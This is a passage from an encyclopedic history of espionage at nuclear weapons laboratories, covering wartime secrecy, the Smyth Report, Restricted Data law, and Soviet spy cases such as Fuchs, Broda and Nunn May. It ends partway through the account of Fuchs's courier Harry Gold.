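# Espionage at Nuclear Weapons Laboratories, from Los Alamos to the Present

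## What did the weapons laboratories have to protect?

Nuclear espionage is the theft of nuclear weapons secrets for a foreign state. The best-documented cases come from the American and British programs, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. From 1941 onward, physicists, technicians and at least one secretary passed information from those programs to the Soviet Union. From the late 1970s, American investigators also pursued suspected leaks to China, and in a few cases they established that classified information had gone there. Most of the cases concern weapons laboratories, the government centers that design nuclear weapons or engineer their parts, and the plants and research stations around them. The information worth stealing from these places depends on how a nuclear weapon works and on how much of the work of making one depends on information.

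### Bombs and the material for them

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron splits a nucleus, it releases more neutrons, which split more nuclei. If enough suitable material is close together, this chain reaction can release an enormous amount of energy in an instant.

Physicists call such material fissile, and the two kinds used in bombs are uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than one percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, a slightly heavier variant, or isotope, of the same element. Because the two isotopes are chemically identical, a plant has to separate them by their small difference in mass, which is slow and expensive. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. Reactors make it by exposing uranium-238 to neutrons, and chemical plants then extract it from the radioactive fuel.

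The simplest nuclear weapon is the gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another so that together they can sustain a chain reaction. The bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945 worked this way. Plutonium does not work well in a gun-type bomb because its chain reaction starts too early, before the pieces have properly met. The scientists at Los Alamos, the wartime design laboratory in New Mexico, therefore developed the implosion bomb, which uses explosives to compress a core of plutonium or uranium and was much harder to engineer. They tested one in July 1945, and the United States dropped a second on Nagasaki on August 9. Thermonuclear warheads followed in the 1950s. In these, a fission explosion sets off a second stage that includes fusion, the joining of light nuclei. The later Chinese cases mostly involve warheads of this type.

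Designing these weapons cost far less than producing the fissile material for them. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime program, spent about $1.89 billion through the end of 1945. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) estimates that about 80 percent of this went to the plants that produced fissile material and only 4 percent to Los Alamos. The site-by-site table in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which draws on the same official history, puts Los Alamos at $74 million. A single uranium separation plant, K-25 in Tennessee, cost $512 million, about seven times as much. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb." Germany's wartime effort supports his point. Its physicists made mistakes, but Wellerstein argues that Germany's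 failure to turn laboratory understanding into industrial production mattered more.

Cost is only a rough guide to how much a thief could save. A rival who obtained a design for nothing would still have to build the plants. But the United States paid for several routes at once because nobody knew which would succeed. It separated uranium by three methods, made plutonium as well, and spent another $27 million on heavy water plants in case the graphite in its plutonium reactors did not work. A rival who knew which routes had worked could avoid some of that spending.

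### The sites

The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* describes the project's three main centers. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium, raising its share of uranium-235. Hanford, in Washington state, ran the reactors that produced plutonium. Los Alamos designed and assembled the bombs with at most a few thousand of the project's roughly 130,000 workers.

Two more weapons laboratories followed. Sandia, in Albuquerque, began as a branch of Los Alamos in 1945 and became a separate laboratory in 1949. It engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads. Lawrence Livermore, in California, opened in 1952 as a second design laboratory and a competitor to Los Alamos. The important British laboratory was Harwell, the atomic research establishment that the government set up in Oxfordshire in 1946. It was chiefly a reactor and research center, but some of its staff also worked on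 the British bomb.

According to the National Park Service, military control of the American sites effectively ended on January 1, 1947, when the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took them over from the Army. The commission's weapons work passed in the 1970s to the new Department of Energy (DOE), which owns the laboratories today.

### Four kinds of secret

The weapons laboratories had to protect at least four kinds of secrets, some easier to pass on than others.

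The most basic secret is that something works. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who wrote the official account of the project, explained in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962) that before the American effort began in 1940, scientists everywhere already knew that neutrons split uranium, that a chain reaction might follow, and in principle how to separate the isotopes. They did not know whether any of this would yield a usable weapon. They learned that it would from the bombing of Hiroshima. A secret of this kind can be stated in a sentence, and nobody can keep it once the weapon has gone off in public. But news of an explosion does not reveal more specific secrets of this kind, such as that a given method of separating uranium succeeds on an industrial scale or that implosion can be made to work.

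A design covers the parts of a particular weapon, their dimensions, materials and arrangement, and the calculations behind them. It is the kind of secret that is easiest to put on paper, and a physicist who has worked on it can also remember a good part of it.

An industrial process is the method of making fissile material in quantity. Two of Smyth's examples of secrets withheld in 1945 concern such processes. One was the nature of the barriers through which the Oak Ridge diffusion plant forced uranium gas, and the other was that xenon, a gas produced by fission, absorbed unexpectedly many neutrons, which nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. Process knowledge can be written down, but it fills a great many documents. Wellerstein notes that by January 1947 the project's patent officers had gone through more than 8,500 technical reports and 6,300 notebooks and had listed 5,600 inventions. A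 spy can steal a decisive item from such a collection, as the xenon problem shows, but can hardly steal all of it, and the recipient must still build the plant.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as knowing how a metal behaves when it is machined, which test anomalies matter, or when a calculation has gone wrong. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave newcomers to Los Alamos five introductory lectures, and the notes became a secret handbook, the *Los Alamos Primer*. The handbook was not enough on its own. The scientists who ran the project spent much of their time teaching, according to *Where Do, and Should, Science and Science Education Happen?*, and after the war the laboratories went on passing skills from one generation to the next. Because people carry this knowledge, a stolen file does not contain it, though a long visit or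 a job offer may transfer some of it. A patient engineer can also turn part of a skill into a written procedure.

### What the United States published itself

On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, American newspapers carried the contents of a government book on how the atomic bomb was developed. The book was *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, commonly called the Smyth Report. General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, had commissioned it in the spring of 1944.

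Scientific administrators wanted the Smyth Report published because they thought citizens could not judge nuclear policy without facts. The officials responsible for secrecy expected leaks whatever they did, because so many people had worked on the bomb, and they wanted an official account to set the limit of what anyone could say. In his foreword, Groves warned that disclosing anything further could bring severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

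Smyth at first meant to write everything down and cut the secrets afterwards, though by the time he drafted the Los Alamos chapter he was already leaving out numerical constants, as *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (2012) recounts. He and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, then agreed on a test for each item. It had to matter for understanding the project as a whole, or else be of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists. It also had to meet at least one of these further conditions:

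- Competent scientists generally knew it already.
- They could deduce or guess it from what they knew, given that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on the production of bombs.
- A group of fifteen scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

The condition about deduction left much less to count as secret, because it excluded anything a good physicist could infer once Hiroshima had shown that a bomb was possible.

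The published text therefore explained the physics, identified which methods of making fissile material had succeeded, and outlined how they worked. It left out the approaches to assembling the bomb, the metallurgy of plutonium and much of the chemistry. Of the four kinds of secret, the United States revealed much about what works and withheld designs and process details. It could not have published tacit knowledge even if it had wanted to.

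Officials disagreed about whether publishing the report was wise. Groves thought the technical details were the real secret and that rivals could gather the general outline from newspapers. His critics thought the outline was the valuable part, because a newcomer could use it to avoid wasting effort. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, was alarmed when he first read the text, and changed his mind only after Groves and James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior figure in the project, had argued with him. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called the publication "a serious breach of security" in 1947. Dwight Eisenhower complained in 1952 that it had revealed the exact locations of the production plants. The French nuclear scientist Bertrand Goldschmidt thought the report was invaluable to any country starting out, but that publishing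 it was still right on balance because total silence would have led to worse leaks.

Smyth thought nobody could estimate how much the report had helped other countries. He wrote that publications and spies had probably both mattered little compared with the basic principles and the certainty of success, and that a delay of "a few months, or even a year or two" did not seem very important by 1962. He noted that the Soviet Union had built a hydrogen bomb quickly even though the United States had released nothing official on it. That shows a rival can manage without an official account, though such an account could still help. He also said that news of the wartime spies had removed his last doubts about publishing, presumably because they had given away more than he had. But he was judging in hindsight, as he half admitted, and his reasoning applies only to a country that had the spies.

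The critics seem to have been right on the narrower question of whether the Smyth Report was useful to other countries. Readers could learn from it which of several expensive routes led somewhere, which American planners had spent a great deal to find out, and by early 1946 the Soviet Union had a Russian translation in print. The Army's first printing mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect had nearly prevented the Hanford reactors from running, without identifying xenon as the cause. The Princeton edition of September 1945 dropped the sentence, but the Russian edition included it.

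The *Smyth Report* (Smyth, 1945) did emphasize physics, and that emphasis has colored popular histories ever since. Graham (2025), in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, goes much further, describing the report as an intelligence operation that misled other countries by making the bomb look like a feat of physics. "Misinformation" is the wrong word, though. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, objected in a letter printed with the article that the report was accurate and was meant to show what was still secret and what was not. Smyth himself told readers in the preface that secrecy had affected both the content and the emphasis.

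Outsiders could work out a lot from the report. In another letter under Graham's article, the son of one participant describes how physicists at the University of Pennsylvania who had never worked on the bomb held seminars to reconstruct the science behind it. They submitted a book manuscript in 1946. Security concerns delayed it until 1948, and officials persuaded them to leave out one subject, implosion.

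### Restricted Data and clearances

Congress replaced these improvised rules with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946). The bill was fairly liberal at first, and the final text still lists the sharing of information among its aims. It also provides for exchanges with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy, once enforceable safeguards against destructive uses have been devised. But in February 1946, while the bill was before the Senate, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Legislators toughened the section on "Dissemination of Information" and renamed it "Control of Information."

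That section created Restricted Data, the legal category for information on nuclear weapons and on plutonium and enriched uranium, which the law calls special nuclear material. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the definition now in force, from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, covers the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever thought of it, until the government declassifies it, whereas ordinary military information becomes secret when an authorized official classifies it. The 1946 Act and its 1954 successor are the only American statutes that have set up a program to restrict information in this way, according to *Security Classification of Information*, a history and manual of the system.

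The doctrine is broad. In 1979 DOE obtained a temporary injunction against the magazine *The Progressive* over an article on the hydrogen bomb compiled from public sources. The law also treats spoken information the same as documents, which matters for the cases in which a scientist talked but handed over no paper.

The 1946 Act shut out Britain too, although British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The 1954 Act loosened the system so that private companies could build reactors, and a 1958 amendment let the United States and Britain share weapons information again. The 1954 Act also provided for a second category of information, which officials later named Formerly Restricted Data. It mainly concerns the military use of weapons and, despite its name, is still classified.

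To see Restricted Data, a person needs a clearance, which is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that he or she can be trusted with secrets. At DOE, the fuller clearance is called Q and the more limited one L. The holder must also need the information for the job. Compartmentalization is the strict form of this rule, under which each worker learns only what his or her own task requires. Smyth belonged to several wartime groups that had orders not to communicate with one another, and he joked that he was "not being legally allowed to talk to myself." These measures work well against outsiders but much less well against cleared insiders who need the documents for their work, and most of the people in the table below were cleared insiders.

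### Four grades of case

Public debate about the laboratories has often treated very different kinds of conduct as the same. This report classes a case as *proven espionage* if a conviction, a confession or the recipient's own files establish that someone knowingly gave secrets to a foreign state or its scientists. The classification depends on the evidence rather than the charge, because prosecutors have often settled for lesser offenses and some spies were never tried. A case is *suspected espionage* if investigators had reason to think a secret had reached a foreign state but could not prove who passed it, or could not prove that their suspect had passed anything.

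*Mishandling* means that someone copied, removed or kept classified data against the rules, with no proof that a foreign state received it. *Concealed foreign ties* means that a researcher hid a foreign post, payment or affiliation from the laboratory or investigators. The offense is the concealment, and the research may have been entirely unclassified.

| Case | Site | Years | Recipient | Grade |
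|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | British program, Los Alamos, Harwell | 1941–1949 | Soviet Union | Proven espionage |
| Melita Norwood | British metals research association | 1937–1972 | Soviet Union | Proven espionage |
| Alan Nunn May | Montreal Laboratory, Canada | 1945 | Soviet Union | Proven espionage |
| Theodore Hall | Los Alamos | from 1944 | Soviet Union | Proven espionage |
| David Greenglass | Los Alamos | 1944–1945 | Soviet Union | Proven espionage |
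| George Koval | Oak Ridge; Dayton, Ohio | 1944–1946 | Soviet Union | Proven espionage |
| "Tiger Trap" suspect (never charged) | Livermore | to 1981 | China | Suspected espionage |
| Peter Lee | Los Alamos | 1985 | China | Proven espionage (admitted disclosure) |
| W88 warhead information (source never identified) | Unresolved | by 1995 | China | Suspected espionage |
| Wen Ho Lee | Los Alamos | 1993–1997 | None shown | Mishandling |
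| Turab Lookman | Los Alamos | 2017–2018 | China (talent program) | Concealed foreign ties |

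## How did Soviet spies enter the British atomic program?

By the summer of 1941 British scientists had made a detailed case for building an atomic bomb, but the United States had not yet committed to one. Soviet intelligence therefore first learned of the bomb in Britain, where it also got much of its information on the American program for the next three years.

### The MAUD report

In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at Birmingham University, realized that a bomb might need only a small amount of uranium-235. A committee code-named MAUD then ran research at several universities and reported to the government in August 1941. *The Viennese Connection* (Brown, 2009) explains that the report had one part on "the bomb" and another on "the boiler," meaning a reactor. The committee judged that a huge industrial effort might produce a uranium bomb before the war ended.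 It also mentioned that a reactor would make a new element, later named plutonium, which might replace uranium in a bomb. A reader in Moscow would have learned mainly that competent people expected a bomb to work and which material they had chosen for it.

A copy reached Moscow, along with the comments of a government panel. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, thought the source was "almost certainly" John Cairncross, according to a 1995 review of his book in The New York Review of Books. Cairncross was a civil servant and one of a group of Soviet agents recruited from Cambridge. In 1941 he was private secretary to Lord Hankey, the minister who chaired the Cabinet's scientific advisory committee.

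Pavel Fitin, who ran foreign intelligence for the Soviet security service later called the KGB, wrote in a memorandum that the first atomic material came from Cairncross at the end of 1941. Burrell (1998) reported the memorandum in *Did the fifth man hand the A-bomb secret to Russia?* when Rupert Allason and a former KGB officer, Oleg Tsarev, published it. The historian Donald Cameron Watt objected that such a release showed what the KGB wanted people to believe. His objection was reasonable, since Allason admitted relying on Tsarev for the Russian documents.

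Some further support comes from notes that a Russian journalist took in the KGB's archive in the 1990s. In *Yellow Notebook No.1*, Vassiliev (2007) copied a request from late 1941 that the London station check a report about uranium-235 through "Liszt," whom he identified as Cairncross. The station replied in December that Liszt could not find out why two American scientists had visited Britain. The KGB evidently thought Cairncross was worth asking about uranium, but the notes do not record him handing over the MAUD report.

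Cairncross admitted other spying but denied this leak. In a note that The New York Review of Books printed in 1994, he wrote that a clerical error had put his name on the advisory committee's minutes. He said he had done little for the committee beyond finding transatlantic passages for American scientists. He blamed Donald Maclean, a diplomat and fellow Soviet agent who had access to the committee's papers in 1942. The KGB had also once identified the source as Maclean, code name "Leaf," in a footnote to documents it prepared for a Russian journal.

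The case for Maclean is weak. Maclean's access in 1942 cannot explain material that Fitin dated to 1941. "Leaf" may also be a misunderstanding of "Liszt," because Russian spells the composer's name and the word for leaf the same way. The confusion goes back to Venona, the American program that partly deciphered Soviet intelligence telegrams. The Wilson Center's *Venona London KGB* reproduces a London message of September 23, 1941, with material from "LEAF [LIST]." The codebreakers could not identify the agent, but they noticed that the opening words matched those of later messages carrying Maclean's material. If Leaf and Liszt were one man, the KGB's footnote is really evidence against Cairncross. Tsarev worked on both the book that Cairncross cited against Maclean and the later one that named Cairncross, so neither version is independent of him. Even so, Cairncross is the likelier source.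 He worked for the right minister at the right time, and by his own account he was arranging travel for visiting American scientists, the subject the KGB was questioning him about.

The leak did not immediately start a Soviet bomb project. According to Cook's *Radioactive Leak*, Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected it was a trick to draw the Soviet Union into useless research. But by November 1942, the Soviet leadership was preparing a decision on uranium, and Moscow ordered the London station to get more intelligence.

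### Klaus Fuchs before New York

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and Communist Party member who fled to Britain in 1933, when the Nazis came to power. After war broke out, the British interned him as an enemy alien, first on the Isle of Man and then in Canada. He was back in Edinburgh by 1941, when Rudolf Peierls recruited him to work on the bomb at Birmingham and took him in as a lodger.

Fuchs was a walk-in, meaning that he offered information to an intelligence service unasked. He went to Jürgen Kuczynski, an exiled German communist, who put him in touch with the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. *Klaus Fuchs*, a history by MI5, Britain's domestic security service, dates the offer to late 1941. Fuchs confessed only to spying from 1942. A KGB message from January 1944, recorded in Vassiliev's notes, gives August 1941. That date seems the most credible, because Fuchs had a motive to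 understate how long he had spied and the KGB did not. If it is right, he offered the project's secrets within months of joining it.

Fuchs said in his confession that he had meant only to tell the Soviet authorities that work on the bomb was going on, and that they then asked for details. From 1942 his courier was Kuczynski's sister Ursula, a GRU agent with the code name Sonya, who lived in England under her married name, Beurton. He met her regularly in Banbury, Oxfordshire, and gave her documents, which at this stage came mainly from his own work. A Soviet report quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Klaus Fuchs* describes theoretical calculations on fission and on making a uranium bomb, which Moscow rated highly. In 1944 Fuchs told his New York contact that he had described the general production scheme while still in Britain. He promised production drawings only in March 1944, after reaching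 New York.

In August 1943 Fitin complained that the KGB and the GRU were pursuing the same small circle of scientists and might expose each other, and he asked for all the GRU's atomic agents. The KGB took Fuchs over from the GRU after he sailed for New York late that year with a British team. Its New York officers found that the GRU had given him neither guidance nor any assessment of his material.

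### What MI5 knew about Fuchs

The first warning came in 1934, when the German consul in Bristol told the local chief constable that Fuchs had been a communist organizer and election speaker. Reynolds (2003), in *How atom spy slipped security net*, found no sign in MI5's released files that anyone had examined the claim, although Prime Minister Clement Attlee later said that someone had. The police distrusted the claim because it came from the Gestapo, but the Gestapo, however biased, was well placed to know who the German communists were.

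In 1941 MI5 asked the chief constable of Birmingham whether Fuchs's politics had attracted attention. The chief constable said they had not, that Fuchs took only a "passive" interest in politics, and that Peierls had vouched for him. MI5 still had concerns, according to Kassimeris and Price (2023) in *'What did you do to them Klaus?'*, but Fuchs got his clearance. *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, a post on Coldspur, a researcher's blog, adds that the checks dragged on for months while the ministries let him work, which later horrified some MI5 officers. Letting him work also made it harder to refuse him clearance, because the project would have had to give up a man it was already using.

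MI5 took up the question again in 1943. Daphne Bosanquet, a security officer, had an informant's report that Fuchs took a minor part in political propaganda, and a two-week check of his mail had turned up nothing. She thought he could stay, since he had worked for some years without causing trouble. Her colleague A. d'Arcy Hughes rightly objected that a clever man with access to the highest secrets would not cause trouble but might well pass information to "undesirable quarters." This time Hughes's own colleagues overruled him. By then, Fuchs had been in touch with Soviet intelligence for more than a year.

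Another MI5 officer, Major Garrett, then argued that Fuchs would be "rather safer in America," where he would find it hard to contact communists. In 1944 Garrett also advised against mentioning Fuchs's "proclivities" to the American authorities. MI5 had judged the risk of communism by whom a man associated with and had not considered that Soviet intelligence might seek him out.

### Broda and Nunn May

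In August 1943, while Fuchs was still working for the GRU, the KGB's main source on the bomb was Engelbert Broda, an Austrian chemist at the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. MI5 knew a good deal about his politics. He had led communist students in Berlin, the police reported in 1938 that he headed a group of Austrian communists in London, and the British had interned him twice.

Hans Halban, a refugee physicist from Paris who worked on reactors, recruited Broda anyway in late 1941. When MI5 raised the matter, the government department that employed the scientists answered that Broda would not work on the more secret part of the project, apparently meaning that he would work on the reactor and not the bomb. Brown points out that the Cavendish scientists talked freely about all their work, and that Broda's chemistry was relevant to both the reactor and the bomb. In May 1943 MI5 warned of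 "a definite risk" that he would pass on what he learned. The next month Michael Perrin, a senior official of the project, said that Broda was now closer to the secret side, because most of the staff on less secret work had left for Canada. The department eventually decided not to send him overseas and left him in Cambridge.

By then Broda was a regular source. He had volunteered a report in 1942 through Edith Tudor-Hart, a Viennese photographer and Soviet agent. According to the KGB's files, he met one of its officers in an underground station on January 24, 1943, and agreed to report every two or three weeks. The Cavendish received American progress bulletins under an exchange agreement, so Broda could report on American work from Cambridge. In March 1944 he supplied an American design for an experimental reactor. That summer a colleague bound for Canada left him the key to the library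 of secret reports, and the KGB had the key copied. Broda refused payment. When he wanted a meeting, he marked a page of the telephone book in a particular London phone box.

MI5 officers wrote in 1953 that they felt sure Broda had spied, "although we have no proof of it." The KGB records that Vassiliev copied prove that he had, though no court ever tried him. The records are transcriptions, not the original papers, but they are detailed and fit what MI5 knew of Broda's job, friends and movements.

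Alan Nunn May, a British physicist and Communist Party member, joined the Cambridge group in April 1942 and moved to the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal the following year. In 1944 he visited the Argonne laboratory near Chicago four times, staying for up to a month. Groves questioned the arrangement that December, and Chadwick told him that May was exceptionally reliable. May later said that his British superiors had unofficially asked him to keep his eyes open in Chicago and to report back without writing anything down.

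In 1945 Alan Nunn May gave a GRU officer in Canada a survey of atomic research in North America and two microscopic samples of uranium. One was slightly enriched in uranium-235, and the other was uranium-233, a fissile isotope that reactors make from thorium. John Cockcroft, who ran the Montreal laboratory, thought May might also have obtained irradiated uranium containing traces of plutonium, which would have greatly helped anyone starting work on chemical separation. May never admitted to passing any.

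Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with documents that led investigators to Alan Nunn May, who confessed in February 1946 and received a ten-year sentence. His confession was incomplete. Shortly before his death in 2003, he said that he had also borrowed research reports from the Montreal laboratory's library for his contact to copy. The laboratory's theorists alone wrote 80 secret reports, which covered much of modern reactor theory. History of Rights' *Alan Nunn May* maintains that the Canadian spy ring never put atom bomb research at risk. That is probably true of weapon design, which was not May's field, but it understates the importance of the library reports, because the Soviet Union needed reactors to make plutonium.

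### Norwood and Pontecorvo

Melita Norwood was a secretary at a metals research association that did work for the British project, which gave her access to other people's papers. The police almost caught her in 1938, when they broke up a spy ring at Woolwich Arsenal, according to The Independent's *Espionage*. In 1992 Vasili Mitrokhin, a KGB archivist who had copied the agency's files, identified her to the British as the agent "Hola." According to an account carried by Magzter, she passed on important secrets from the atomic weapons program, and Moscow awarded her the Order of the Red Banner for them.

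The evidence that Norwood spied is strong. She admitted it when the press named her in 1999, and the British government told Parliament the next year that the authenticity of Mitrokhin's information was beyond doubt (Hansard, 2000). She never faced trial. A parliamentary committee found that a junior MI5 officer had decided the case was not worth pursuing, and it called the failure to refer the case to the government's law officers "serious," according to The Irish Times' *MI5 criticised over KGB spy*. Her medal is weaker evidence of the atomic papers' value, since the KGB was rewarding an agent with decades of service.

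Bruno Pontecorvo had excellent access to the atomic program, but no espionage by him has been proven. Halban hired the Italian physicist in 1942. Coldspur recounts that he worked alongside Nunn May in Montreal, and he later worked at Harwell. In 1950 he disappeared to the Soviet Union with his family. TIME's *GREAT BRITAIN* described him as leaving with "nobody-knows-how-much secret information," and the amount is still unknown. His departure gave the Soviet Union whatever he knew, including tacit knowledge, but it does not prove that he had passed on anything earlier.

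The timing of Bruno Pontecorvo's flight has aroused suspicion. Kim Philby, the Soviet agent who represented British foreign intelligence in Washington, could read the embassy's telegrams on atomic energy, according to Prospect's *The divided life of Bruno Pontecorvo*. He could have warned Moscow if Pontecorvo's name came up. A warning might have made a spy run, but it might equally have frightened an innocent communist who had just seen Fuchs go to prison, so this evidence leaves Pontecorvo a suspect without proving he was a spy.

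### Fuchs at Harwell

Fuchs, who had given the Soviets the principle of the plutonium bomb while at Los Alamos, returned to Britain in 1946 and became head of theoretical physics at Harwell. That year Michael Serpell of MI5 repeated Hughes's objection, writing that Fuchs's political quietness did not "in the least alleviate the danger." Roger Hollis, a future head of MI5, saw nothing to suggest that Fuchs was likely to spy. Henry Arnold, Harwell's security officer, had his own doubts, and MI5 watched Fuchs for several months from January 1947. Kassimeris and Price explain that it found nothing because he had temporarily broken off contact with the Soviets. In 1948 Harwell dismissed three junior researchers for their communist connections but kept Fuchs.

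Fuchs did resume contact with Soviet intelligence. In his statement of January 1950, extracted in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he said that at Harwell he grew uneasy about the information he was giving and began to sift it. He dated his last handover to February or March 1949. He may have sifted the information, but a man who expected prosecution had reason to say so. MI5 had no evidence of its own to check his account against. It had intercepted his mail and telephone calls from July 1949, after the last handover, and found nothing incriminating. His conviction rested solely on his confession, according to The National Archives' *Emil Julius Klaus FUCHS*.

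### Vetting, scarce scientists and American trust

MI5 vetted Fuchs badly. It looked for political agitation, which a competent spy avoids, and was reassured by his silence. But better vetting would have helped only if someone had acted on the findings. Although MI5 judged Broda correctly in May 1943, he had the key to the library a year later.

Soviet spies were able to enter the British atomic program because it needed scientists, and many of the best were refugees, left-wing or both. The government knowingly cleared people whom it would have refused in peacetime. In December 1943, Hollis wrote a memo on J. D. Bernal, a communist physicist who was helping to plan the D-Day landings, saying that the value of Bernal's work to the country might outweigh the risk that he would tell the party about it. MI5 never detected a leak from Bernal. A rule strict enough to exclude Fuchs would have excluded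 Bernal as well, so the decision to employ known communists is easier to defend than it looked in 1950.

The British did little to limit the damage once they had accepted the risk, and that is hard to defend. The department had promised to keep Broda away from secret work, but nobody enforced the promise. Cockcroft was not much stricter. In late 1945, as the Nunn May case was breaking, he told a departing French colleague, Lew Kowarski, to take no written documents home, but added that a little notebook hardly counted as one. Kowarski took all his laboratory notebooks, with data on a reactor and on plutonium production, to the French embassy in London. He was not spying for the Soviet Union, and he had his director's approval, but a laboratory that treated notebooks this way could not have stopped a spy from taking secrets out.

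The Americans made matters worse by accepting British clearances without checking for themselves, though on Garrett's advice they had not been told the fact that might have made them hesitate. Their own checks might not have done better, since they had cleared Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, who also spied at Los Alamos. Turning Fuchs away would not have stopped leaks through Britain either, because American reports were going to Cambridge under the exchange agreement. In a November 1944 plan, the KGB noted that most of its information on the American project was coming from its station in England.

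The American and British governments reacted after secrets had already been passed. In April 1946, with the Nunn May case fresh, President Truman told Attlee that the United States would not help Britain build an atomic energy plant. When the British arrested Fuchs in February 1950, talks on atomic cooperation between the United States, Britain and Canada stopped, according to the History of Government blog's *What's the Context?* (2020). Attlee's government then introduced positive vetting for atomic workers, under which investigators actively looked into a person's background instead of waiting for adverse information to turn up in the files.

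## How did secrets leave Los Alamos during the war?

At least four people at Los Alamos were Soviet sources: Theodore Hall, David Greenglass, Oscar Seborer and Klaus Fuchs, who moved there from New York in August 1944. The Army had designed its security to keep outsiders away and to stop employees from talking carelessly, but it had let all four work inside.

### Security inside and outside the fence

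Los Alamos was remote, and a barbed wire fence separated its technical buildings from the houses. From late 1943 the authorities regularly censored the mail. They also tried to keep any mention of Los Alamos out of the press, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*.

Groves considered compartmentalization the heart of security and applied it well beyond the laboratories. The Army divided plant blueprints so that no person could learn much from them, and it split orders for raw materials among several suppliers. In June 1943 Groves met Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who headed the Chicago laboratory that developed the plutonium reactors. They agreed on exactly what information Chicago and Los Alamos could share and who could share it.

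Oppenheimer ran Los Alamos itself more openly. He held regular colloquia at which scientists heard about work outside their own groups, because he thought discussion would help them solve problems faster. Under the resulting rule, the scientific staff had broad access to information, while technicians and other workers received only what their tasks required (Carr 2020, *Oscar Seborer*). Safes could be left open as long as someone with access to the papers watched them.

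The Army and the FBI divided the work of catching spies under an agreement revised in February 1942. Army intelligence covered the War Department's employees and civilians under military control, and the FBI covered most of the rest of the country. A spy at Los Alamos was the Army's responsibility, while his courier in Philadelphia was the FBI's. The FBI did not gain authority to investigate people employed on atomic projects until three years after Fuchs first met his American courier, according to *Crime of the Century*. The two services exchanged information, but neither was watching both the spies and their couriers.

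Groves cared most about finishing the bomb quickly, and he decided clearances accordingly. In June 1943 Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party." Groves ordered Oppenheimer cleared the next month regardless of what his file contained, because the project could not do without him. Nobody has shown that Oppenheimer gave secrets away, so the decision looks sound. But weighing talent against risk favored anyone with scarce skills, including Fuchs.

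### What the Army thought it had stopped

The Manhattan Project's official history records more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people, along with about 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 of sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. In 1943, for example, agents investigated several Protestant ministers in the South who had preached about the energy in uranium-235, and traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The total is good evidence of how hard the Army worked to suppress loose talk, but it has little bearing on deliberate spying, because a competent spy would avoid such talk.

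The history's compilers believed that prompt action had prevented the loss of "any substantial amount of Project information." The Federation of American Scientists' *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* dates this belief to 1944, but the New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014) dates the security report to December 1945. The later date seems more likely for the finished text because, according to Gizmodo, Groves commissioned the history only in late 1944. If so, officials were still confident three months after Gouzenko defected in Ottawa.

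They had some reason for confidence. In 1943 investigators found that communists at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California, were passing information through party members to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into harmless posts where it could watch them. In April 1944 the FBI discovered that a Soviet agent had cultivated several employees of the Chicago laboratory. After the employees were dismissed, security officers found highly classified papers in the baggage of one of them, a reserve officer whom the Army had sent to northern Canada.

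These cases show that the Army knew the Soviets were spying and stopped several of their sources, so The New York Times is too broad in describing a "huge blind spot" toward the Soviet Union. The Army was much weaker against people whose contacts did not lead to a consulate or a known party official. The National Counterintelligence Center concedes that the project's agents did not learn of the spying at Los Alamos until late summer 1945, and investigators did not identify Fuchs until 1949.

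### Fuchs and Hall

Fuchs worked mainly on implosion in the Theoretical Division under Hans Bethe. As a member of the scientific staff, he could attend meetings across the laboratory, and Carr thinks he knew something about the work of every major part of it. In New York he had also advised Kellex, the company that designed the K-25 uranium plant, so few people knew as much as he did about both designing the bomb and producing its material.

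Klaus Fuchs's courier was Harry Gold, a Philadelphia chemist who had been stealing industrial processes for the Soviet Union since the 1930s. They first met in Manhattan in early 1944. They agreed that if anyone asked how they knew each other, they would say they had happened to sit side by side at a Carnegie Hall concert.

Fuchs and Gold lost contact when Fuchs was transferred to Los Alamos. Fuchs missed a meeting in the summer of 1944, then missed the fallback meeting. Gold went to his apartment building with a copy of Thomas Mann's *Joseph and His Brothers*, in which he had written Fuchs's name so that he could claim to be returning a borrowed book. Fuchs had gone, so Gold's Soviet superior sent him to Fuchs's sister, Kristel Heineman, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Gold met Fuchs again through her early in 1945, when Fuchs came to visit. Army secrecy had unintentionally hidden Fuchs from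 the KGB for about half a year.

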